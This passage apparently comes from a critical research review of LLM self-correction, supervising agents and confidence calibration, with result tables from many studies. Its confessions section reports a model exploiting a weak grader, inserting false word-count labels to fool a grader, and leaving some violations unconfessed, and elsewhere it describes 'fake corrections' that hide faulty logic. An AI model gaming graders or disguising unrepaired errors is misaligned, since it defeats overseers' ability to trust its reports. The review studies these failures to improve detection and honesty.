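| Response | During the first solution | During later solutions |
|---|---|---|
| True correction: finds the error and repairs it | 67.1% | about 5% |
| Fake correction: changes the wording but keeps the faulty logic | 32.4% | 64.2% |
| Refusal: denies the error or leaves it in place | 0.5% | 31.1% |

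Fake corrections are the most worrying, because a reader who skims the trace will see what looks like a repair. The prompt signalled that there was an error, so the 67% does not measure how often the model detects errors spontaneously. The errors also came from the first fifth of the text. The model had built much more reasoning on them by the time of the later solutions, so the decline may reflect how long an error had gone uncorrected as much as any weakness of later solutions.

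Differences between problems make other comparisons hard to interpret. For example, Jiang and colleagues cut off correct solutions partway and had the model finish them again. The result was wrong less than 1% of the time for first solutions and 18% of the time for later ones. But the model produced a third or fourth solution only for problems it kept trying to solve, and these are probably harder.

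### Higher accuracy and weaker self-assessment

Rechecking may not help a model judge which of its answers to trust. *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* (Sha, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on 17 models from five series. Larger models reasoned better but were not reliably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and in some series the smallest models did this best. Sha and colleagues attribute this to long, deterministic reasoning traces, which raised accuracy but made self-evaluation worse. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's traces, passed the weakness on to the small model.

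One possible explanation is that, after a long trace, the model rates an answer that its own text has already argued for at length, so right and wrong answers may look equally well supported. However, Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that all the tasks involved manipulating digits. Such tasks have fixed procedures, and the result may not extend to questions where reasoning brings up new evidence, such as those about a medical case.

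*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) provides some support from a wider range of subjects. Models were more confident when they reasoned before answering, and their confidence rose more when the answer was wrong. This increased the share of confident mistakes and worsened calibration for most models. Part of the difference between right and wrong answers could be a ceiling effect, since a model already 95% confident in its right answers has little room to become more confident.

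*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* found that accuracy usually rose more steadily with the confidence models stated after solving a problem than with the confidence they stated beforehand. Working through a problem can therefore provide useful information about the answer, although a longer reasoning trace sometimes obscures that information.

### Training on self-written critiques

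If ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't distinguish useful checks from useless ones, an obvious remedy is to train on examples of useful ones. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, did this in four steps:

1. The model solves a mathematics problem. It then receives the problem and its own solution, with a request to critique whether the solution is correct.
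2. Software compares the answer that the critique reaches with the known answer, and discards the critique if they differ. This leaves critiques that correct wrong solutions and critiques that confirm right ones.
3. The model trains on the remaining critiques, learning to write them when it is given the problem and the solution.
4. In a round of reinforcement learning, the model writes eight attempts at each of about 17,000 competition-level problems. GPT-4o scores the reflective passages in each attempt from 0 to 10, and this score counts alongside the reward for a right answer.

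The filter in step 2 checks only the final answer a critique reaches. GPT-3.5's critique of its gift-bag answer would have passed because it reached $24, even though it blamed a figure that was correct. GPT-4o's scoring in step 4 is stricter. A passage gets at most 2 points if it calls a correct step wrong or confirms a wrong one, and 3 to 5 if it is vague or repeats faulty logic. Finding and fixing an error earns 6 to 8, and the top scores are for insights such as verifying the answer by a different method.

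The main baseline, self-distillation, trains the model on the same number of its own correct solutions, without critiques. The table gives average accuracy on two years of the AIME, an easier mathematics test and graduate-level science questions:

| Starting model | Before training | Self-distillation | Critiques (steps 1–3) | All four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 | – |
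| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 47.2 | 46.1 | 47.3 | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 | 65.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 | – |

The critiques hardly helped the models with 1.5 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues suggest that models this small may lack the capacity to use critiques. But DeepScaleR gained 3.4 points from the reinforcement learning that followed, so small models can still improve with a different training signal.

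The critiques' effect on the 7-billion-parameter model is probably smaller than it looks. Wang and colleagues tried seven mixes of correcting and confirming critiques, and the 61.7% in the table comes from the mix that scored highest on the test questions themselves. The other six scored between 60.2% and 60.8%, still ahead of self-distillation but by less than two points.

The benefit of GPT-4o's scores is also unclear. With the smaller DeepScaleR, accuracy on the 2024 AIME levelled off at 42% to 44% when training rewarded only right answers or only good reflection. Accuracy peaked at nearly 49% when training rewarded both, but the main results list 44.2% on the same test for the model trained on both, hardly better than with either reward alone.

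These figures all measure improvement in answers. To measure reflection, Wang and colleagues count the words that signal it and report the share that occur in correct answers. This share rose from 0.38 to 0.54 for the 7-billion-parameter model. But the share can rise because a model answers more questions correctly, even if it gets no better at detecting errors. For example, if a model wrote ten such words in every trace, the share would equal its accuracy.

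A more direct test had the model review another model's solutions to 30 AIME problems, 7 of which were right. Before training, it corrected one wrong solution and spoiled two right ones. After training on the critiques, it corrected four and spoiled one, and after all four steps it corrected nine and spoiled one, leaving 15 right. The untrained model solves about 17 of the 30 when it works alone, so it would have done far better to ignore the solutions than to review them. Training may mainly have taught it to solve the problem again without being swayed by the solution it was given, which is useful but different from detecting errors.

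### Rewarding only the analysis

*ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with the problem that a final-answer reward reinforces everything in the trace. Training alternates between ordinary GRPO and a correction stage. The correction stage uses wrong answers to problems that the model gets right between a third and two thirds of the time. The model is told that its answer was wrong, then writes an analysis of the error and a corrected solution. If the new answer is right, the update reinforces only the analysis.

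On five mathematics tests, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 64.8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 74.6% to 77.8% for one with 7 billion. GRPO alone reached 62.5% and 76.4%, so more than half of each gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning. Prompting the untrained models to check their answers helped much less, adding 0.4 points for the smaller model and nothing for the larger one.

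Because the prompt tells the model that its answer was wrong, this method trains the model to fix mistakes but not to detect them. During training, the larger model's success rate on the collected mistakes rose from 15% to a peak of 32%. However, it solved these same problems at least a third of the time in fresh attempts. As in the review of AIME solutions, seeing a wrong solution seems to have made the problem harder, and training seems to have removed much of that effect.

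### Rewarding an honest report

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report its failures without requiring it to fix them. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, it receives another message requesting a "confession". In the confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

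A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A single combined reward would give the model an incentive to hide its shortcuts. With separate rewards, a model that admits to cheating on a test gets a higher reward for the confession and the same reward for the answer.

In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence instead of counting reliably. These labels could fool a careless grader, but the first sentence, labelled 12, has 11 words. The model wrote in its confession that it had failed to meet this requirement.

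OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as breaking instructions, exploiting flaws in the grading and making up facts. On average, the model broke an instruction without confessing it in 4.4% of all cases. Because that total includes cases where the model did nothing wrong, the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth. Some confessions were false alarms, which a developer would have to weigh against the violations that confessions reveal.

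Another experiment deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, which scored higher but became less accurate. Over the same period, its confessions became more honest, until it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account with evidence is usually easier to write than a consistent false one that will get past the grader. This may not hold for a more capable model that can easily invent a convincing story. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, with small-scale training.

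Of the trained methods in this section, confessions provide the most direct evidence about detection, because OpenAI scored the reports against what the model had done. But training may have increased the model's willingness to report problems more than its ability to find them. In the word-count example, the confession revealed a doubt already present in the model's reasoning, that its counts might not be exact.

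In a January 2026 follow-up quoted by Willison (2026), four OpenAI researchers compare confessions to an anonymous tip line on which a model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for its bad behaviour. They hypothesise that this will produce maximally honest confessions. However, a model can't confess mistakes it hasn't detected. Almost all the violations that the model failed to confess involved ambiguous instructions or undetected mistakes, which OpenAI interprets as a sign of confusion rather than deception. But undetected mistakes matter most to someone trying to catch a wrong date or a faulty proof.

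## Dividing solving and supervision among several agents

Some systems use a second component, the meta-agent, to check a model's work instead of training the model to check its own. The meta-agent may be a different model, a copy of the same model with different instructions, or an ordinary program.

### The supervision cycle and its failures

Most of these systems repeat a short cycle. The solver produces an answer or part of one. A trigger, such as a fixed interval or a disagreement between two models, starts a check. The supervisor examines the work and may then accept the answer, order a retry with a hint or a search for more documents, or hand the problem to another solver. The cycle ends when the supervisor accepts an answer or the system reaches a limit on rounds or tokens.

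A supervisor that is a copy of the solver has the same gaps in its knowledge. If the solver wrongly writes that Clara Schumann gave her last public concert in 1892, the supervisor may well approve the date.

Shared blind spots like this can make a supervisor much less useful than its average accuracy suggests. If a solver gets 20% of its answers wrong and the supervisor misses 30% of those errors, 6% of all answers are wrong but approved. If the supervisor has the same knowledge gaps as the solver and misses 90% of the errors, the figure is 18%, hardly better than the 20% without a supervisor. Testing the supervisor on another model's mistakes would not reveal the problem.

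False alarms do harm too, because they can lead the solver to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Every check also takes computation, including the many that find no error.

When a supervised system beats a single solver, the supervisor's judgement is only one possible reason. Each explanation needs its own comparison:

| Possible source of the gain | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
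| Extra attempts | The solver alone, with the same amount of computation |
| Outside feedback | The solver with the same documents or test results, but no supervisor |
| A second model's abilities | The second model solving the task alone |
| The supervisor's judgement | The same number of interventions, on answers chosen at random |

Few experiments include all of these. Those in this section also used GPT-3.5 or open models with at most 70 billion parameters as solvers, so the comparisons within each experiment matter more than the scores.

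### Debate among copies of one model

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Each copy is both a solver and a critic, and all have the same information apart from the text they exchange.

Huang and colleagues, who showed how much early self-correction relied on answer keys, also compared debate with a majority vote. They used three copies of GPT-3.5 on the full set of 1,319 GSM8K problems. Each copy answers once at the start and once more in each round of debate, so two rounds take nine responses. A single response was right 76.7% of the time.

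| Responses per problem | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

The experiment that introduced this form of debate compared it with a vote among three answers, and in that comparison debate looks slightly better than voting. When both methods use nine responses, voting scores 5.2 points higher, a difference of nearly 70 problems. The second round of debate brought no improvement.

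Huang and colleagues argue that debate is another way to find the answer that several attempts agree on, except that the models do the voting. It probably does worse partly because the answers stop being independent. If nine solvers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If the other eight adopt the first solver's answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time. The experiment doesn't show how often a persuasive wrong answer spread this way.

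A debate among different models might do better, since they are less likely to share the same mistakes. But a vote among those models would also benefit from their differences, so it would be the right baseline for the debate.

### Training a planner and a solver together

In *ReMA*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave two copies of a model different jobs. The planner, which has no information that the solver lacks, writes a plan for the problem. The solver receives the problem with the plan and solves it. For the gift-bag problem, the plan might be to work out how many guests will come, then multiply by the price of a bag.

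Training uses reinforcement learning and alternates between the two copies, updating one while the other stays fixed. The reward for both depends mainly on whether the final answer is correct. This makes plans that lead the solver to right answers more likely, along with solutions that make good use of the plan.

In the main version, the planner writes once, before the solver starts. It never receives the solution, so it can't detect mistakes in it. This version therefore tests the benefit of dividing the work more than it tests monitoring.

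Wan and colleagues included a valuable control, a single model trained to write a plan and then a solution in one response. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests:

| Model | Chain of thought, no new training | Trained to solve | One model trained to plan and solve | Separate planner and solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.1 | 25.5 | 25.6 | 26.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
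| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 53.1 |

Separating the two jobs raised the average score by between 1 and 2.25 points over the single planner-solver. Even that probably overstates the benefit, because the average weights all seven tests equally and two of them are tiny. With Qwen, the separate agents solved three more of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME and two more of the 40 on another competition. Those five problems account for almost the whole gain, since the gains and losses on the other five tests nearly cancel out.

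The agents also learned to judge which of two replies to a prompt was better. On this task, the separate planner and solver did best with Llama-3.1 (68.3%, against 67.0% for the single planner-solver), but with Qwen they did worst of the three trained versions (70.2%, against 72.4%). Neither set of results is strong evidence that two agents are better than one.

A smaller experiment is more informative about what a planner can learn. The planner had to choose whether to break each problem into parts, rewrite it in simpler terms or leave it unchanged. A planner with 8 billion parameters learned to use the more elaborate options on harder problems. One with 1 billion parameters soon left every problem unchanged, which Wan and colleagues attribute to its difficulty in producing correctly formatted instructions.

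They also tried a version in which the planner can supervise the solver by reading its progress and replying over several turns. Accuracy rose from about 55% to 70% on the training problems and by about 5% on average on the seven tests. However, the result depended heavily on the limits on turns and length. With some settings, training collapsed and the agents produced endless repetition or empty replies.

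### A small model supervising a larger one

*Meta-R1*, whose supervisors have only 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, goes further than a plan written in advance. Its supervisor checks the work while a reasoning model is still writing:

1. Before the solver starts, the supervisor lists the known facts, the goal and the constraints, and rates the problem as easy, medium or difficult. The rating determines the style of reasoning and how much the solver may write.
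2. Software divides the solver's text into chunks of five paragraphs and counts certain words in each. Many calculation words, such as "therefore" or the equals sign, trigger a check for factual errors. Many words of hesitation, such as "wait" or "maybe", trigger a check for loops and pointless changes of strategy. If more than five chunks pass without a check, the supervisor looks for both kinds of problem.
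3. If the supervisor finds a problem, it writes a diagnosis and a suggestion. The software forces these words into the solver's own reasoning, and the solver continues from there.
4. When the solver reaches its limit (30 chunks for a medium problem and 40 for a difficult one), the software inserts a sentence announcing that it has finished thinking, which makes it answer.

The trigger looks less selective than its description suggests. Calculation words have to make up more than 0.6% of a chunk's tokens, so two equals signs in 300 tokens are enough. A single "wait" in 300 tokens meets the threshold for hesitation. Most passages of mathematics would qualify, so the trigger probably works much like a fixed schedule.

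The supervisor is also much smaller than the solver and has no search tool, test results or correct answers. Any benefit has to come from reading the text separately and looking for specific faults.

With the 3-billion-parameter supervisor, a 14-billion-parameter solver raised its average score on three mathematics tests from 84.0% to 87.0% while using 31% fewer tokens. The paper's headline figure of 27.3% is a relative gain on the AIME, where it compares a score of 70.0% with 55.0%. A version of the solver trained to write short answers scored the 55.0%. Without that training or a supervisor, the solver scored 64.4%.

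Removing one stage at a time shows what each contributed. These figures are for the smaller supervisor:

| | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Tokens | Harder problems (MATH500) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 94.2 | 2,129 | 93.5 | 3,844 |
| All stages | 95.9 | 691 | 94.5 | 2,903 |
| No planning | 95.7 | 983 | 94.2 | 3,307 |
| No checks during solving | 94.5 | 650 | 93.8 | 2,770 |
| No forced stop | 95.8 | 971 | 94.4 | 3,096 |

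The checks produce most of the gain in accuracy, and the other stages reduce token use. Without the checks, the system used less than a third of the solver's usual tokens on school arithmetic but was hardly more accurate than the solver alone. On the harder problems, the checks raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, or three or four problems out of 500.

The supervised system used fewer tokens than the solver alone, so longer reasoning can't easily explain these gains. This makes them better evidence for supervision than the debate results. But a fixed reminder to check the last few lines, inserted at the same points, might have worked as well as the supervisor's advice. The ablation didn't test this, so it can't show that the supervisor found real errors.

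### A supervisor with more models and more documents

Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents and adds the best passages to the model's prompt. One search is often not enough for a question that combines several facts. For example, to find where Clara Schumann's husband was born, a system may first need to search for his name, Robert Schumann, and then for his birthplace, Zwickau.

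MetaRAG, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, built around GPT-3.5, tries to work out why an answer may be wrong before it searches again. It has three steps:

1. **Monitor.** GPT-3.5 answers from five passages. A small model trained specifically for question answering answers from the same passages, and software measures how similar the two answers are on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. If the similarity is 0.4 or more, the first answer stands.
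2. **Diagnose.** Otherwise, GPT-3.5 judges whether it could answer from memory, and another model judges whether the passages contain enough information. GPT-3.5 also compares its answer with descriptions of three common faults, such as incomplete reasoning.
3. **Re-plan.** If neither memory nor the passages are sufficient, GPT-3.5 writes a new search query. If only one of them is, it answers again from that source alone. If both are, it rechecks any statements that the passages don't support.

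The cycle can run up to five times. This supervisor has information that the solver lacks, including a second opinion from a specialist model, a separate check on the passages and the results of new searches.

On 500 questions from the 2WikiMultihopQA test, MetaRAG matched the reference answer exactly 42.8% of the time. Reflexion, in which the model also criticises its own answers, did so 31.8% of the time. Removing the list of common faults lowered MetaRAG's score only to 40.6%, a difference of 11 questions. Removing the checks on both memory and passages lowered it to 30.6%, below Reflexion's. So the benefit came mainly from choosing the right source and searching again when necessary, and only slightly from criticising the reasoning.

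Two years later, Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the experiment and found a much smaller advantage. The table gives the percentage of exact matches in each study:

| | HotpotQA, 2024 | HotpotQA, 2026 | 2Wiki, 2024 | 2Wiki, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 24.6 | 30.8 | 18.8 | 28.9 |
| Reflexion | 30.0 | 30.8 | 31.8 | 31.2 |
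| MetaRAG | 37.8 | 34.2 | 42.8 | 33.4 |

In the reproduction, MetaRAG's lead over Reflexion on 2Wiki shrank from 11 points to about 2. On HotpotQA, MetaRAG led the next-best method by 0.6 points, or three questions out of 500. The reproduction marks this difference as statistically significant, but three questions are too few to support that. On a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, two of the other methods beat MetaRAG on 2Wiki.

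Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková nevertheless conclude that MetaRAG kept its relative advantage. They suggest that the scores may have been lower because OpenAI had updated GPT-3.5, the original paper left out details of the search and the baseline prompts, and the two studies used different questions. The survey by Liu and colleagues, published after the reproduction, still describes the method as significantly outperforming earlier work.

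The reproduction also found that the supervisor intervened too often. Lowering the similarity threshold lets more first answers stand, and this improved the results on 2Wiki up to a point:

| Threshold | Exact matches | Interventions per question | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 37.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 38.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 35.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

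Halving the number of interventions raised accuracy by nearly five points. The best threshold may differ on new questions, since these scores come from the same 500 questions used to find it. But if the supervisor had relied on good evidence of error, intervening half as often should not have helped so much.

The diagnoses were also doubtful. When GPT-3.5 judged that a 2Wiki question needed a search, it called the passages insufficient in 66% of cases. The separate checking model found that the passages supported the answer in 73% of the same cases. Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková take this to mean that the evidence was often there and GPT-3.5 had trouble combining it. The checking model may also have been too lenient, since only a third of MetaRAG's answers matched the reference answer. Exact matching rejects some correct answers that are worded differently, but probably too few to explain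 such a large gap.

This supervision is expensive. On HotpotQA, MetaRAG made about 15 requests to the model per question. It scored 3.4 points higher than a single search and answer, but 500 questions cost $37.66 instead of $1.30, or 29 times as much. Neither study compared supervision with a vote among a similar number of ordinary answers.

Using GPT-4o-mini to put the search results in a better order helped more, raising MetaRAG's score on HotpotQA from 34.2% to 40.1%. None of this gain required better self-monitoring, and some of it came from adding a newer model to the system.

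The same change sharply lowered the score of a rival system, SIM-RAG, whose supervisor is a small trained model that decides only whether to keep searching. With Llama-3.3-70B as the solver, SIM-RAG scored 43.1% on HotpotQA, slightly above MetaRAG's 41.5%. With the reordered documents, SIM-RAG fell to 18.7%, while MetaRAG rose to 46.7%. Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková suspect that SIM-RAG's supervisor had adapted to one search system during training. A supervisor may therefore need retesting whenever another part of the system changes, even if the change is an improvement.

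### A supervisor that can check the answer exactly

*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the supervising model with a program that checks whether an answer is right. The system, SOFAI-LM, first gives the problem to a fast model. If the answer fails, the program lists what went wrong and the model tries again, up to 15 times. If the model still fails or stops making progress, the program passes the problem to a slower reasoning model. Earlier versions used a formal planning program as the slow solver.

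The decision to switch therefore depends on actual failures, unlike in Elenjical and colleagues' router, which chose a path before any attempt.

One task was graph colouring, in which the solver must give each point in a network one of a limited number of colours so that no two linked points have the same colour. The program checks every link and reports each pair that breaks the rule. The solver could have found these pairs from the prompt, but the program finds them without mistakes.

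The other task was repairing faulty computer programs. Here the supervisor does have information the solver lacks, because it runs each repair on hidden tests. If a repair fails, the solver can receive the input that caused the failure, the expected output and the actual output.

With Granite 3.3 8B as the fast model and DeepSeek R1 8B as the slow one, the results were:

| Task | Reasoning model alone | SOFAI-LM |
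|---|---|---|
| Colouring graphs with 25 points | 2 | 42 |
| Repairing Python programs | 37 | 70 |
| Repairing C++ programs | 40 | 73 |

The whole system was also faster on average than the reasoning model alone. The reasoning model solved only 2% of the colouring problems by itself, so nearly all the system's success on them must have come from the fast model and the checker.

This is impressive engineering, but a poor test of whether language models benefit from metacognition. The reasoning model had one attempt and no feedback, while the fast model had up to 15 attempts and an exact account of each failure. Repeated attempts can achieve a lot when a program can check each result. Even without feedback, a solver with a 3.6% chance of success per attempt would solve 42% of problems within 15 independent attempts.

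The actual attempts were not independent. Khandelwal and colleagues had the models always pick the most probable token, so repeating a prompt would have given the same answer. A useful comparison would take 15 random samples from the fast model and use the same program to find any that work. Giving the reasoning model the same feedback and number of attempts would also show whether combining two models matters.

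Khandelwal and colleagues found that the form of feedback matters. On graph colouring, a structured list of errors spread over several lines worked better than the same content on one line. Keeping only past problems and their correct solutions in the system's memory worked better than also keeping all the failed attempts.

For tasks like these, SOFAI-LM shows that a low-compute solver with a reliable checker can be a better choice than a more deliberate solver without one.

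### How errors pass from one agent to another

A second agent can inherit the first one's mistakes. When SOFAI-LM hands a problem from its fast model to its reasoning model, it can pass on the problem alone, or include the fast model's best attempt or the full record of attempts and feedback. The reasoning model did best with the problem alone on graph colouring, but the extra material helped on program repair.

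Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that this depends on how much of a solution a repair has to change. Each faulty program contained one local error, so a failed attempt narrows down where to look. In a graph, changing one colour can create conflicts elsewhere, and even a nearly correct colouring may have to be completely redone. An old attempt then mainly draws the new solver towards the same failed approach. Similarly, models in earlier experiments did worse when they reviewed wrong mathematics solutions than when they solved the problems from scratch.

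Errors also accumulate when each agent builds on the previous one's output. Suppose five agents work in sequence, each makes a mistake in 5% of cases, and any mistake ruins the final result. The chance that all five get it right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues list this spread of errors as a known limitation of multi-agent systems and report that supervision with fine-grained error detection can help. Checking every step, rather than just the final result, can stop a mistake before other agents build on it. If a supervisor repaired 60% of the mistakes at each step in the example, the chance of success would rise to about 90%.

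But false alarms also add up over the steps. If the same supervisor turned 2.5% of correct steps into wrong ones, the chance of success would be only about 80%, and most of the benefit would disappear.

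## Obtaining a confidence estimate from a model

A system that revises only its doubtful answers, or calls a supervisor only for those, must first identify them. It can use a confidence score the model writes in its output, the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, the agreement among several sampled answers, or the output of a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input.

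### A number the model states

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The model might reply "1892, 85%". This adds only a few tokens and works with any model. In a variant that Tian and colleagues tested in 2023, the model gives several guesses with a confidence for each, so it has to consider alternatives such as 1891 before it assigns a confidence to 1892.

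The model produces the number in the same way as any other text, so the "85%" may reflect which numbers are common in such replies as much as any doubt about the year.

### Token probabilities

For a multiple-choice question, software can read the probability that the model gives to the letter of each option. If B gets 60%, the confidence in B is 60%. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so obtaining them takes no extra computation, but not every developer discloses them. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude models as an example of models whose probabilities outsiders can't access.

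Confidence is harder to estimate from token probabilities when the answer is free text. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it reflects uncertainty about the wording as well as the answer. "She last played in public in 1891" and "Her final concert was in 1891" give the same answer, but the model splits probability between them.

A method from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), usually written P(True), avoids this. As Steyvers and Peters describe it, the model first answers, and a separate query then asks whether that answer is true. If the model gives "true" a probability of 42% and "false" 18%, with the rest going to other words, the confidence is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.18), or 70%. This takes one short extra call. But, as in self-correction, the model relies on the same memory that produced the answer.

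Answer probabilities are harder to use as confidence estimates for reasoning models. Once the reasoning trace ends with the conclusion that the concert took place in 1892, the model will give "1892" a probability near 100% in its final answer, whether or not that date is right.

Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, also distorts token probabilities. The original training teaches the model to match how often each continuation occurs in text. Post-training then raises the probability of responses that people or automatic graders prefer. A model that gave the answer 1891 a 50% probability and 1892 a 30% probability might afterwards give them 85% and 10%. The order is the same, but the percentages no longer match how often such answers are right.

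This may partly explain why two claims seem to conflict. Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities consistently separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, citing Tian's work among others, report that stated confidence is better calibrated in models trained on human feedback. Both can be true, because confidence scores can rank answers correctly and still be too high or too low. However, Bhattacharyya and colleagues also call stated confidence more informative in these models, so different definitions don't fully explain the disagreement. It seems best to test both methods on the model being used.

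### Agreement among samples

The share of sampled answers that agree can serve as a measure of confidence without access to probabilities. Suppose a model answers the Clara Schumann question ten times, wording each answer differently. Seven answers give 1891, two give 1892 and one gives 1889. A program that compared the wording instead of the years would find ten different answers.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect made-up answers, deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning. A language model checks whether two answers imply each other, and if they do, they go in the same group. The formula then multiplies each group's share of the samples by the natural logarithm of 1 divided by that share, and adds up the results:

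0.7 × ln(1/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(1/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(1/0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. Unlike the vote share, it depends on how the answers outside the majority are split. A split of 7 and 3 gives 0.61, and a split of 7, 1, 1 and 1 gives 0.94, although 70% of the samples agree in both cases. Another version weights the groups by token probabilities instead of counting samples.

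Semantic entropy describes the question more than any particular answer. It is 0.80 whether the user receives "1891" or "1889", even though those answers have vote shares of 70% and 10%. It is also not a percentage, and converting it to one requires questions with known answers.

The method requires generating ten answers instead of one and then comparing them. Ten samples still give only a rough estimate. If seven agree, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. A more basic weakness, which also affects voting, is that a model can repeat the same wrong answer. If it wrongly answers 1892 every time, the entropy is 0.

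### A probe on the model's activations

To build a probe, researchers have the model answer many questions with known answers. For each question, they record the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally), often at the last token. They then fit a classifier that predicts from these activations whether the model's answer is right. The simplest classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

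After that, producing an estimate takes almost no compute. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trace this approach to Kadavath and colleagues as well, and report that probes and fine-tuning generally give better estimates than prompting alone.

A probe requires access to the model's internals and many marked answers, and it must be refitted for each model. It may also rely on patterns that have nothing to do with whether an answer is correct. If the model happened to get most of the training questions about concerts wrong, the probe might flag every question about a concert. Yax and colleagues found a related problem when they trained models to predict their own accuracy. Beyond the training questions, the predictions mostly tracked how consistent the answers were, so they could still miss confident mistakes.

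### How overconfident current models are

According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, smaller models are overconfident on most kinds of task, and larger models mainly on difficult ones. Results from 2026 fit this pattern. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, has a calibration error of 9% on one test and 50% on another.

The lowest figures come from *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of stated confidence with up to 600 answers per model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, the revised version of Dai's *Rescaling confidence*, used general knowledge, school arithmetic and common misconceptions. The highest figures are for Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert-level questions. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* takes them from a leaderboard that Scale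 AI published in February 2026. The table gives calibration errors in percent:

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus | GPT-5 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ConfidenceBench* | 9 | 7 (Opus 4.6) | 7 (GPT-5) |
| Filling gaps in proofs | 12 | 13 (Opus 4.5) | 12 (GPT-5.2) |
| Knowledge, arithmetic and misconceptions | 15 | – | 8 (GPT-5.2) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 50 | 46 (Opus 4.6) | 49 (GPT-5 Pro) |

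The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because Scale AI squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. The overconfidence is still severe. GPT-5 Pro got 32% of the questions right, and with an error of 49%, its stated confidence may have averaged as much as 81%.

The exam probably makes models look somewhat more overconfident than they are. It includes only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, which favours questions with a tempting wrong answer. A 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse also suggested that about 30% of the official answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and a model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong and appears overconfident.

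Some models have become much better calibrated. On ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 was right only slightly more often than Opus 4.5 (76.0% against 74.5%), but its calibration error was half as large (7% against 14%). By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 55% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.37. Stating 55% every time would have given it a better score of 0.25, so its percentages, taken literally, were worse than no information about individual answers.

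Models with the same average error can also differ at the top of the confidence scale, where users are most likely to rely on a model without checking. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had the same average error on the proof task. When they expressed near-maximum confidence, GPT-5.2's accuracy was within one percentage point of its stated confidence, while Gemini 3.1's differed by 12 points.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) shows that a model's high stated confidence can be of little use. In its test of question-answering agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. When the evidence was buried, it gave 118 of 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more. A user who checked only the other five would have found 4 of the 26 mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels, and was close to calibrated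 when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

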